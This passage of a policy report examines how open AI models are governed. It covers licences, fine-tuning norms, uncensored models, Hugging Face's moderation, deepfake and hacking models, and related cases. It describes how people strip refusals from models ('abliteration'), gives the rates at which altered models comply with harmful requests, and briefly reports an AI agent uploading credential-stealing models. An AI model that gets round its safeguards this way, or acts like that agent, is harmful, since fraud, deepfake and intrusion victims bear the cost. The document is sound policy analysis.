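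Nobody seems to have measured whether model cards reduce harm. To do so, researchers would have to test whether people use a model differently after reading a warning, or whether well-documented models are involved in fewer incidents. Liang and colleagues' experiment measured only downloads, which could rise even if every new user ignored the section on limitations.

### Which licences developers choose

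Most models on Hugging Face have no licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues found licences on almost 650,000 of 1.7 million models (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, 2025). Toscano looked at about 20,000 models that came up in searches for "open" or "open source", and found no licence on nearly 60 per cent of those labelled open (*State of the Source at ATO 2025*, 2025). By default, copyright law lets only the owner copy or change a work, though many users probably treat unlicensed models as free for any use. Licences are more common on popular models, and Erfan and colleagues found one on 73 per cent of those with more than 100 downloads.

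McDuff and colleagues, who promote use-restriction licences, reported that these covered 12.1 per cent of models, while ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5 per cent. Both figures must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 per cent of all 1.7 million models would exceed the number with any licence. Use-restriction licences therefore covered roughly 79,000 models, or under 5 per cent of the total. That count includes any licence that forbids particular uses, such as the RAIL family and the licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

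The licences spread quickly after BigScience published the first one for BLOOM. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) ranked RAIL licences second among licence types by number of models, but only fourth by downloads. Image generators used them most, because of Stable Diffusion. According to McDuff and colleagues, use-restriction licences rose from almost none to more than 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022. If the two counts are comparable, their share has since fallen, although McDuff and colleagues still describe adoption as growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and then back.

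### How restrictions disappear

Use restrictions reach the users of a derivative model only if its developer passes them on. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 pairs of models, each pair being a derivative and the model it came from. In 15 per cent of pairs the licence had changed, usually to a less restrictive one. For example, Google requires anyone who shares a derivative of Gemma to include a copy of its agreement. But when developers changed the Gemma licence, they most often chose the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which contains Google's restrictions. The other 85 per cent of pairs kept the same licence, which is fairly encouraging, though many had started with a permissive licence that developers had little reason to change.

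The restrictions almost disappeared when people built applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences in four steps:

1. They collected the licences of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and linked each model to the datasets it named.
2. They searched GitHub for applications that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models.
3. They analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment.
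4. They compared the licences at each stage using a set of rules covering almost 200 licence clauses.

By these rules, 17.5 per cent of the links from datasets to models broke the original terms, as did 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links from models to applications. In 85 per cent of the violations in applications, the developer had used a model with an AI-specific licence, which often restricts uses, and published the application under a permissive licence. Only 0.4 per cent of applications built on such models kept the model's terms.

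The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on which set of rules is applied. It fell to 3.2 per cent when Jewitt and colleagues used a European Union set written for conventional software, which does not cover the special duties in AI licences, and to 1.1 per cent with a set from an earlier study.

The higher figure may also include developers who broke no rule. BigScience's licences require people to pass on the restrictions when they share a model or let others use it online, but the study checked whether the code loaded a model, not whether the developer had redistributed it. Many applications contain only an instruction to fetch the model from Hugging Face. The 0.4 per cent figure is better evidence of what users see. Someone who reads an application's licence will almost never learn that the model it uses has restrictions.

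Developers also neglect much lighter duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models and applications with the MIT, Apache or BSD licences. These allow almost any use, but people who redistribute the work must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Only 3.2 per cent of 4,077 models had both, compared with 74.2 per cent of 16,408 applications on GitHub. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, 7 had both. Even when a model had both, applications kept its copyright notice in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. Developers drop even terms that hardly anyone would dispute, which suggests that most of those who drop use restrictions are not objecting to the ethics behind them.

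### No known enforcement

As of December 2026, nobody was publicly known to have enforced a RAIL licence, in court or otherwise, though licensors may have sent private warnings. McDuff and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that courts had not tested clauses of this kind, and wrote that tools for tracking whether people obey them were "severely lacking".

Courts have enforced ordinary open-source licences. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified software to share the source code. A software owner can often prove such a breach by comparing the two programs' code. RAIL licences restrict how people use a model, so to prove a breach the licensor usually has to know what someone did with it, perhaps on a private computer. Scanning an application's code can reveal which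 model it uses, but not whether someone is using that model to harass people.

McDuff and colleagues suggested a public channel for complaints and technical ways to trace a model or its output, such as watermarks. Tracing might help a licensor find out where a text came from, but someone would still have to investigate how people had used it and pay for any legal action. If the licences deter cautious companies, court records would not show it, and nobody seems to have counted how often it happens.

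### Why some habits spread

Developers seem to adopt the habits that a platform makes easy. GitHub displays a project's files, and programmers have long expected to see one named LICENSE. Hugging Face instead asks for a licence label in the header of the model card, which is the README file. Jewitt and colleagues found 97 per cent of the licence information they collected there in README files and 3 per cent in dedicated licence files. Similarly, many more derivative models have a card now that software can write part of it.

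Developers also have a reason to write the parts of a model card that attract users. *Learning From the Best* found that the documentation most closely linked to a model's popularity helped people understand the model, try it, find related work and cite it. The analysis did not separate cards that explained a model's limitations from cards that were simply long, so it cannot show whether disclosing limitations also attracts users.

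Hugging Face's research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that developers considered the limitations and uses sections the hardest to write. Filling them in properly takes testing that mostly benefits strangers, and publishing the results may discourage people from using the model. Passing on a licence's restrictions takes little work by comparison, but application developers gain nothing from it either.

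Ignorance probably explains part of the pattern too. Jewitt and colleagues found that developers could have resolved 86 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence for the application. Many may therefore not have known about the problem. But large companies with legal departments also leave out basic licence texts, so better information alone is unlikely to be enough.

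Toscano suggested that platforms require developers to choose a licence when they upload a model. That would quickly reduce the number of models without a licence. A compulsory section on limitations would be less certain to help, since developers could fill it with stock phrases unless somebody checked it.

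## Norms among people who fine-tune open models, 2023 to 2026

Organised groups introduced model cards and use-restriction licences, hoping others would adopt them. Since 2023, far more people have taken up fine-tuning on their own, and they share informal expectations.

### The LLaMA leak and cheap fine-tuning

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version did better on most tests than GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large. Researchers had to apply for the weights and agree not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not retrieve the ones people already had, so a single leak was enough to end its control over who could get the weights.

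Fine-tuning was becoming cheap. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They put the cost at under $600 and published the examples and the code. Volunteers were soon fine-tuning LLaMA on a single gaming graphics card. They could run the resulting models on a laptop with llama.cpp, free software that the programmer Georgi Gerganov released the same month.

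In July 2023 Meta offered Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence. Alibaba and Mistral published strong models within a few months, so hobbyists no longer needed leaked files.

### The size of the crowd

Hugging Face grew to 13 million users in 2025. The number of public models on the site rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻), a Chinese news report on the company's summer review. Of these models, 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

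Individuals' share of the activity depends on what is counted. The 39 per cent that Longpre and colleagues found for independent developers in 2025 is a share of all downloads, including those of older models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* quotes figures from the same study for popular new models only, where individual users account for 13.9 per cent. Companies evidently make most of the popular new models, and individuals do more of the adapting and redistributing afterwards.

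Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that in September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. Someone still owns each account but may never have read the page the agent published, and norms that rely on pride or embarrassment work less well when the owner isn't paying attention.

### Habits the crowd keeps

The most visible habit is naming the base model from which a derivative was made. Hugging Face has tags for this, which also record whether someone fine-tuned or compressed the base. One upload from August 2026, adapted for a particular type of chip and downloaded 32 times, named Unsloth's compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B as its base, so a user could trace it back through Unsloth to Alibaba. Another upload had no tag but named its base in its title. Developers have practical reasons for naming the base, because users want to know what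 a model is good at and which software will run it, and a famous name helps them find it.

Many people also share their methods and data, including people whose models others condemn. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined models on Hugging Face that they classed as uncensored, and could tell from the public pages how developers had made 98 per cent of them. Of 1,620 that developers had trained or fine-tuned, 637 (39 per cent) listed their datasets, nearly all of which were public. Erfan and colleagues found the same share for popular models of all kinds. Most companies disclose less about the data behind their open models, though a fine-tuning dataset is much smaller and easier to publish than the data used to train a model from scratch.

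Volunteers also publish compressed versions of new models. One pseudonymous account did this for so many early models that users discussed it on Reddit when the uploads slowed. These versions help people without expensive hardware, but volunteers often make them for ordinary and uncensored models alike, so a dozen smaller copies of a single uncensored model can quickly appear.

The community is strictest about false claims. From 2023 Hugging Face ran a leaderboard that ranked open models by their scores on standard tests, and a developer could climb it by training a model on the test questions. Users looked for models with suspiciously high scores and posted their evidence in public discussions, and the staff flagged the offending models. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran an AI writing company, announced Reflection 70B, which he said was based on Llama 3.1, as the best open model in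 the world. Users who ran the published weights could not reproduce the scores. Some compared the files with Meta's and concluded that the base was the older Llama 3. Within a week Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself.

Ostrom would have recognised this as monitoring by users. Anyone can download a model and test it with little effort, and developers who want an audience don't want to be embarrassed. But the users were protecting each other from wasted time and misleading scores, and they have shown much less interest in protecting outsiders from models that answer requests they should refuse.

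### Who should decide what a model refuses

People who have downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusals. Many in the fine-tuning community believe they should be free to do so, and that users rather than makers should decide what a model refuses. A software engineer who publishes uncensored models argued for this view in a widely shared essay in May 2023, and the arguments have changed little since. Nobody seems to have surveyed how common the view is.

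One argument is that refusals reflect the culture of the company that trained the model. The engineer wrote that popular models had mostly absorbed American values, and that other countries, political parties and religions should be able to have their own models. The clearest example is a change that few people outside China would call reckless. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that it had altered to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

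Some experimental evidence suggests that refusals vary with a model's origin. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) based some test prompts on Chinese regulations and others on European ones. Altered Western models answered more of the Chinese set, while altered DeepSeek models answered more of the European set (80 per cent, compared with 74 per cent of the Chinese set). Sokhansanj suspects that developers train their models more thoroughly on the rules of their own region. The test covered only a handful of models from each region, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

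Researchers and other professionals have a second argument, which is that their work often involves subjects that models avoid. Lin and colleagues counted 1,390 models that developers had made for tasks such as programming, medical questions and computer security. Defenders may need a model to explain malicious code, and a cautious model may not distinguish them from attackers. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that after American models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used a Chinese model to investigate. The incident supports having a choice of models, but it doesn't show that investigators need models with no refusals.

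The third argument is about ownership. The engineer thought that a program on his own computer should do what he asked, without arguing. Mozilla's chief technology officer applies the same idea more broadly, describing a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," he writes. None of these people asked a company for permission, and a company that could switch off or restrict their tools would have power over them. The engineer added that anyone who wants to build their own safety rules into a model needs to start from a model without someone else's rules.

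All three arguments have merit, but they justify less than the community often thinks. The cultural argument supports different refusals rather than none. A model that followed the values of a particular religion would presumably still refuse to help someone defraud a pensioner. The ownership argument is most convincing when the altered copy stays on its owner's computer. Someone who publishes the copy also decides for everyone who downloads it, and for the people those downloaders may harm, who had no say.

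Removing a model's silly refusals also tends to remove its useful ones, so a novelist who wants a convincing villain can end up using the same model as a fraudster who wants a convincing email. Sokhansanj found that ordinary models answered almost none of the prompts asking for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing, while altered models answered more than 75 per cent. The increase was smallest for prompts inviting prejudice, perhaps because the people altering the models cared less about those.

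Lin and colleagues looked for evidence of what people do with such models:

- Of 229 applications on GitHub that used one, 14 had purposes the researchers classed as malicious, namely sexual role-play and storytelling. Most of the others had harmless purposes.
- Of 52 websites, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Twenty-five used a model commercially although its licence forbade this.
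- On three underground forums, 32 listings concerned uncensored models. Most advertised applications, and in others experienced users taught beginners to build their own.

"Malicious" is a broad label here, since sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. But one of the websites, Muah.AI, reportedly hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse. The site banned these prompts and began removing them, and some users then looked for ways around the ban.

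These findings suggest that most visible use is erotic or harmless and a smaller part is criminal. They provide little evidence about private use, which researchers cannot observe, and they describe the models of 2025. By late 2026, leading open models were matching the scores of the best closed ones on some tests within two to five months, according to 凤凰网. Removing a model's refusals may therefore expose more dangerous abilities each year. Filtering the training data, as EleutherAI did, could reduce that danger.

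### Counting uncensored models

Both Lin and colleagues and Sokhansanj tried to count uncensored models on Hugging Face in 2025.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 1 July 2025 | 9 September 2025 |
| Models counted | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Downloads | About 179 million | 43.1 million |
| Models tested | 84 uncensored, 22 ordinary | 20 altered, 5 ordinary |
| Unsafe requests answered | 69% and 23% | 80% and 19% |

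Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 text models, mostly by searching for 15 terms associated with uncensored models. Many model pages lacked details, so the team built a network linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, then trained a program to classify the others from their descriptions and their neighbours in the network.

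The resulting figure of 11,598 includes models that never had many refusals to remove, because the researchers defined an uncensored model as one without proper filtering and ethical safeguards. The most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with almost 20 million downloads. The list also contains two of Mistral's own instruction-following models, EleutherAI's GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo. Together, these seven models account for about 73 million downloads, or 40 per cent of the total. Perplexity's altered version of R1 is also on the list and has the second most likes.

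Compressed copies make up about three-quarters of the list. Without them, about 2,950 models remain, including the ordinary ones. The study therefore gives a fair estimate of how many pages offer a model that refuses relatively little, but it greatly overstates how many separate models people have deliberately uncensored.

The researchers measured the program's reported accuracy of nearly 99 per cent on models that other sources or their own makers described as uncensored, and on models whose makers mentioned safety training. A base model like Mistral's fits neither group, so the figure does not show how well the program classifies such models. The program also misclassified Llama-3.2-1B, which does have safety training, apparently because its model card warned about unpredictable output.

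Sokhansanj used a simpler method, searching names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored". The words included "roleplay", so the search probably caught some models adapted for fiction with no change to their refusals. It found 8,608 repositories, about 0.4 per cent of Hugging Face at the time, and their combined downloads were close to those of a single popular Qwen model. They came from 1,303 accounts, but five of these received 61 per cent of the downloads. If a few accounts distribute most of the copies, a platform could reach much of the audience by dealing with them, at least until others took their place.

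The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Across the tests, models advertised as uncensored answer far more unsafe requests than ordinary models do, though many still refuse some. The number of new models grew rapidly after the LLaMA leak. Lin and colleagues found 42 in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj saw signs of a slowdown later in 2025, and neither study covers 2026.

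### Norms that work against a safety agreement

An agreement on open models would depend on people keeping the original safeguards when they modify a model, or at least not publishing versions without them. The fine-tuning community enforces some of its norms quickly and well. But a developer who publishes an uncensored model can meet nearly all of those norms by naming the base model, sharing the data and reporting honest test scores. Many users would thank the developer for releasing a model without safeguards, which the agreement would prohibit.

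Enforcement might end even the helpful norms. Researchers could find thousands of uncensored models because their makers labelled them openly and said where the models came from. If a label led to removal or prosecution, developers would have good reason to leave it off.

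## Hosting platforms as rule-makers, 2022 to 2026

Most people who publish derivatives do so through Hugging Face or a few similar sites, and these sites can enforce rules that the fine-tuning community would never have adopted. A volunteer group can only criticise or expel a developer, while a hosting platform can take down the model's page and close the developer's account. Hugging Face had this power when GPT-4chan appeared in June 2022, but it did not write a policy on how to use it until two months later.

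### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face revised its community policy in June 2023. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company called consent a core value and applied it both to what users see on the site and to how models represent people. Consent gave the company a standard to apply while the law had not yet settled what rights people have over AI uses of their work, image and private information.

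ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, holds copies of the policy from 2026. The policy uses the term "Restricted Content" for what users may not post, including:

- content designed to damage computer systems or break into them, or that attempts to generate malicious code;
- any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content that is made without explicit consent or used to harass someone;
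- hate speech, bullying and terrorist content;
- unlawful, defamatory, fraudulent or deliberately deceptive content;
- other people's private information or intellectual property, without permission;
- abuse of the site itself, such as mining cryptocurrency on it or rewarding people for likes.

Hugging Face may also act against content that is not on the list as the technology changes.

Rules like these are easier to apply to a photograph than to a model. A moderator can ask whether the person in a photograph agreed to its publication, but an image generator can produce pictures of almost anyone, and nearly any model that is good at programming can write some malicious code. The moderator therefore has to judge what a model is for. Hugging Face acknowledged in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that moderating models is unusually difficult, and said it would consider where a model came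 from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

Anyone can flag a model they think breaks the rules. The company prefers users and developers to settle conflicts in public discussions, and has said it will intervene only when necessary. If it does, it can remove the content, block access to it, or suspend or close the account. A user who disagrees can complain to the company or, unlike Yannic Kilcher in 2022, go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

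The policy is part of Hugging Face's *Terms of Service*, a binding agreement between the company and each user. It is more than a norm because the company could in principle sue a user who broke it. But users did not negotiate the agreement, and ConductAtlas notes that anyone who keeps using the site for ten days after a change counts as having accepted it. A woman whose face someone has turned into a model may not have an account, and so may have no contract to rely on.

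The policy's most demanding rule came from the Australian government. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The wording closely follows Australia's industry standards, which the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, summarises in its *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). eSafety had warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to make sexual images of children, including real children.

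In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms. The company must now enforce the new terms whenever it learns of a breach, or the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Hobbyists may find the terms hard to follow, since they usually cannot inspect the data used to train the models they fine-tune. Still, the communities' charters and licences had not put comparable legal pressure on a platform.

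### How gated access works

Hugging Face built its first gate in a hurry for GPT-4chan. Gating is now a setting that uploaders can turn on for their own models, and it works like this:

1. The uploader writes the conditions of access, and can add questions about, for example, the applicant's employer and intended use.
2. A visitor logs in, accepts the conditions and agrees to share a username and email address with the uploader.
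3. If the uploader has chosen automatic approval, the visitor can download the files at once. With manual approval, the visitor has to wait for the uploader to accept or reject the request.
4. The uploader can later withdraw approval, which stops that person from downloading the files from the page again.

The first kind of gate requires little more than a click, though a record of the click could help a licensor in a dispute. The second kind can keep people out, but the uploader has to read every request and can usually judge it only by what the applicant says. Few volunteers would have time to check thousands of applicants.

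Both kinds also depend on the uploader wanting to restrict access for a good reason. At least one developer has put a gate in front of an uncensored model without making it any safer.

Withdrawing approval doesn't delete copies already downloaded, and anyone who has one can share it without requiring approval. Manual approval can therefore fail if the uploader misjudges a single applicant. Meta vetted applicants for LLaMA, but the model still leaked.

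### Civitai bans models of real people

Civitai is a site for sharing models that generate images. Many of its files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-ons that teach an existing image generator a particular style or face. In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, under pressure from payment processors that did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models.

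Civitai gave the uploaders short notice, and users organised on Discord to save the models. By July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some used software that copied the models in batches. The users gave the models names such as "Test model", so visitors could not tell what they were for, and ran a separate website where people could look up the originals.

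404 Media found the copies with the help of the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models. The list included each file's hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents that can be used to identify exact copies. Hugging Face could probably have used such a list to find these copies automatically, though uploaders could have evaded the check by altering each file slightly.

It was less clear that all the models broke Hugging Face's rules, which did not explicitly forbid imitating a real person. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might have wanted them for satire, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

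A week later the AI news publication Transformer found dozens of models on the site with file names identifying them as tools for making pornography of particular women. One produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that these models clearly broke the policy. Hugging Face executives had called such deepfakes a "massively harmful practice" the year before. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of.

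Transformer sent Hugging Face the links. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all of the models, and had not banned the accounts that uploaded most of them.

The payment processors pressured a platform into deleting tens of thousands of models within weeks, which no open AI community had managed. But they had leverage only over a site whose operators feared losing card payments, and they were protecting their own reputations. Their pressure still made the models harder to find. Only about a tenth had turned up on Hugging Face by July, and people now had to know about the archive to find them.

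### What AI Forensics found in July 2026

A year later, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined a different part of Hugging Face called Spaces. These are small applications that let visitors try a model in their browser, so someone who wants to alter a photograph needs no technical skill. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests:

1. On 25 June 2026 the team collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. For those that produced images or video, a language model read the source code and looked for safeguards. Only 3 per cent checked the output for unsuitable material, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.
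2. The team took the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress a woman in a picture, using one plain request. Seven complied. The woman was herself AI-generated, to limit harm.
3. For a week, the team ran image-editing Spaces of its own that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. It collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and used another model to classify them, checking a sample by hand.

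Of these requests, 73 per cent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. About 7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Fewer than 4 per cent of all requests involved someone recognisable, so most of the apparent targets were not celebrities.

The second test is the most straightforward, although it covered only nine models. By contrast, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

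Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 per cent figure a minimum, because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But they counted requests, not people, and every request failed, so one persistent user could have tried a dozen wordings, while someone who wanted to remove a background might have given up after the first error. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The study shows that many such requests reach ordinary-looking tools, but it does not show what share of Hugging Face's visitors make them.

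Hugging Face has less excuse for the Spaces that AI Forensics describes than for hosting a downloadable model. The Spaces run on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, so the company could switch one off or check each picture before the user sees it, without having to track down copies. A simple filter for explicit images already exists, and the few Spaces with a safeguard typically used it.

Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of its feedback. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). MLex reported that the Commission said it was examining the findings. By then the EU was about to ban "nudification" apps.

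### Models offered for cyberattacks

In November 2026 Transformer published another investigation, this time into uncensored models for hacking. Thousands of models on Hugging Face carried labels such as "abliterated", meaning that someone had found and disabled the part of the model's internals that triggers refusals. The content policy does not forbid this in itself. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model without safeguards was not necessarily designed to break into systems or write malicious code.

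In early October Hugging Face had removed one model whose name stated that it was for "offensive cyber". It was a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, several similar models were still available:

- The developer of the removed model still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals disabled, which by the developer's own tests turned down only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it.
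- A different developer's version of GLM-5.3 was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it on writing working ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type.
- Other developers offered versions of DeepSeek's models for the same purpose.

Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and not the others, and the company did not respond.

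In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safeguards. The practical effect of these abilities is harder to judge. Browser makers usually fix known flaws quickly, so the browser attacks would mainly threaten people who had not updated their software.

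Offensive security work can be legal, as when companies pay specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses before somebody else does. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help defenders but thinks distributing them freely to everyone creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, doubts the benefits justify those risks.

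Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how to disable refusals in this way, told Stokel-Walker that he was torn. He would like researchers to find ways for people to customise models without removing nearly every safeguard. Such models might satisfy a novelist or a security tester who finds the ordinary version too cautious, but nobody could stop others from disabling the remaining refusals.

### Neutral hosting and selective enforcement

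Hugging Face gave up strict neutrality when it adopted a content policy, and it also runs some of the applications itself. Much of the AI industry treats it as neutral infrastructure that should no more judge the models it carries than a telephone company judges calls. There is a good reason to want a neutral host, since one company deciding which models were acceptable could disadvantage competitors or suppress models that reflect unfamiliar values. eSafety compares model hosts to app stores, which act as "gatekeepers". That comparison is closer to what Hugging Face does, though an app store's owner usually reviews programs before publishing them.

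Research value is a better argument for hosting uncensored models, but research does not require anonymous downloads. A security specialist could apply for manually approved access and explain the work. Honest users would lose some time and privacy, and some dishonest ones would still get access. A model named after an actress and a sexual act would be much harder to justify as research.

Hugging Face hosted too many models for its staff to test each one, but some checks take few resources. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a single security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models for hidden malicious programs and found five infected ones. Finding a hidden program is easier than judging what a model is for, but searching for model names that advertise cyberattacks would be even easier. The number of models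 also does not explain why the company left some deepfake models online after journalists had sent it the links.

Hugging Face can act quickly against models that attack the people who download them. In November 2026, security researchers caught an AI agent uploading models that stole passwords and other credentials, and the company disabled all 13 of the agent's pages the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). It has been slower and less consistent with deepfake and hacking models, which harm people other than the downloader. The fine-tuning community's own norms also favor protecting users over outsiders.

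The charge of selective enforcement is therefore largely fair, at least for the models that advertised a forbidden purpose. In October, the company removed a model whose name mentioned attacks but left up the same developer's model that was merely "abliterated", so it may have been following a principle. But it also left up models that other developers openly marketed for attacks. Because the company gave no reasons, developers can only guess what is allowed, and they might conclude that they should give their models vaguer names.

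GitHub has a clearer rule on synthetic media. It forbids projects designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage or suggest this use. GitHub considers the whole context, including how the developer has configured and marketed the project. A similar rule at Hugging Face would still require judgement, but developers would at least know that a generic file name won't protect them if they promote the model's purpose elsewhere.

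Removing models can also push them towards hosts with weaker rules. The archivists moved Civitai's files to Hugging Face, and one of the infected models found in November was still available from another host, Ollama, after Hugging Face disabled it. This limits what any one platform can achieve, but removal still has some effect because many people will download only what they can easily find.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

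On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*). Neither had announced its completion by early December.

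In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and that users could still choose their cloud provider and hardware, without needing Nvidia's chips. These promises matter because the site also supports hardware from Nvidia's competitors, and its neutrality is a large part of its appeal. Huang mentioned safety only briefly, as one of several things Nvidia could help improve. He did not say whether the content policy would change or who would decide difficult cases.

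A promise in a blog post is closer to a norm than to a binding agreement. Nvidia would lose goodwill and perhaps many users by breaking it, but users would probably struggle to enforce it in court. Nvidia would also be making rules for its competitors, since it has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and describes itself as the largest contributor there. And because it sells the chips that people use to train and run open models, it has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face busy and the site's rules loose.

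The sale could also weaken outside pressure. A penalty of A$49.5 million would be serious for a company with $150 million in revenue but trivial for Nvidia. But a large public company may worry more about scandal, and can more easily afford moderators.

Hugging Face's rules were hardly self-governance in Ostrom's sense even before the sale. Users can flag models, argue in discussions and send comments, but the company writes the policy and decides what to enforce. Since no government wrote most of the rules, this is self-regulation by the industry rather than by the community. Nvidia's purchase would move the final decision further from users, to a company whose main business is not hosting models.

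Users who dislike what Nvidia does can move their models to another host, and that threat may discourage Nvidia from favouring its own products. But the same freedom weakens the rules that protect other people, since a developer whose model Hugging Face removes can move it just as easily.

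## The DIYbio codes and iGEM's safety rules

Other groups wrote their own rules for work outside established institutions before developers of open AI models did. Amateur biologists drafted two codes of ethics in 2011. iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering, has developed a safety programme that reviews every project. iGEM can enforce its rules by disqualifying teams that ignore them, but amateur biology has no body that can expel people.

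### Biology outside institutions

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is biological experimentation outside universities and companies. Its practitioners range from complete beginners to trained scientists with their own projects. Kuiken (2020), in *Biology Without Borders*, dates the idea to around 2000, when people began setting up laboratories at home. Some later pooled money and donated equipment to open community labs, the first in Brooklyn in 2010. By 2018 there were nearly 100 such labs and similar spaces on six continents.

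Many projects are simple, such as adding a jellyfish gene to yeast to brew glowing beer. CRISPR, a technique for altering DNA at a chosen place, has made harder ones feasible for amateurs. Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023), in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, report that anyone can buy a gene-editing kit for about $200. The Open Insulin Project, an amateur effort that began in 2015, aims to sell insulin for $7 a vial instead of the usual $175 to $300.

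The law covers this work unevenly. German law forbids gene editing outside licensed laboratories. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health oversees only research that receives federal money or takes place at institutions that receive it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over home-made gene therapies, but it might need a warrant to inspect a home, and Mehlman and colleagues doubt it could afford to police thousands of homes. American amateurs therefore depend heavily on what they expect of each other.

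Mac Cowell and Jason Bobe started DIYbio.org, a website and network for amateur biologists, in 2009. Bobe wanted a place where members could work out problems too big for any one of them, including safety and regulation.

### Two draft codes

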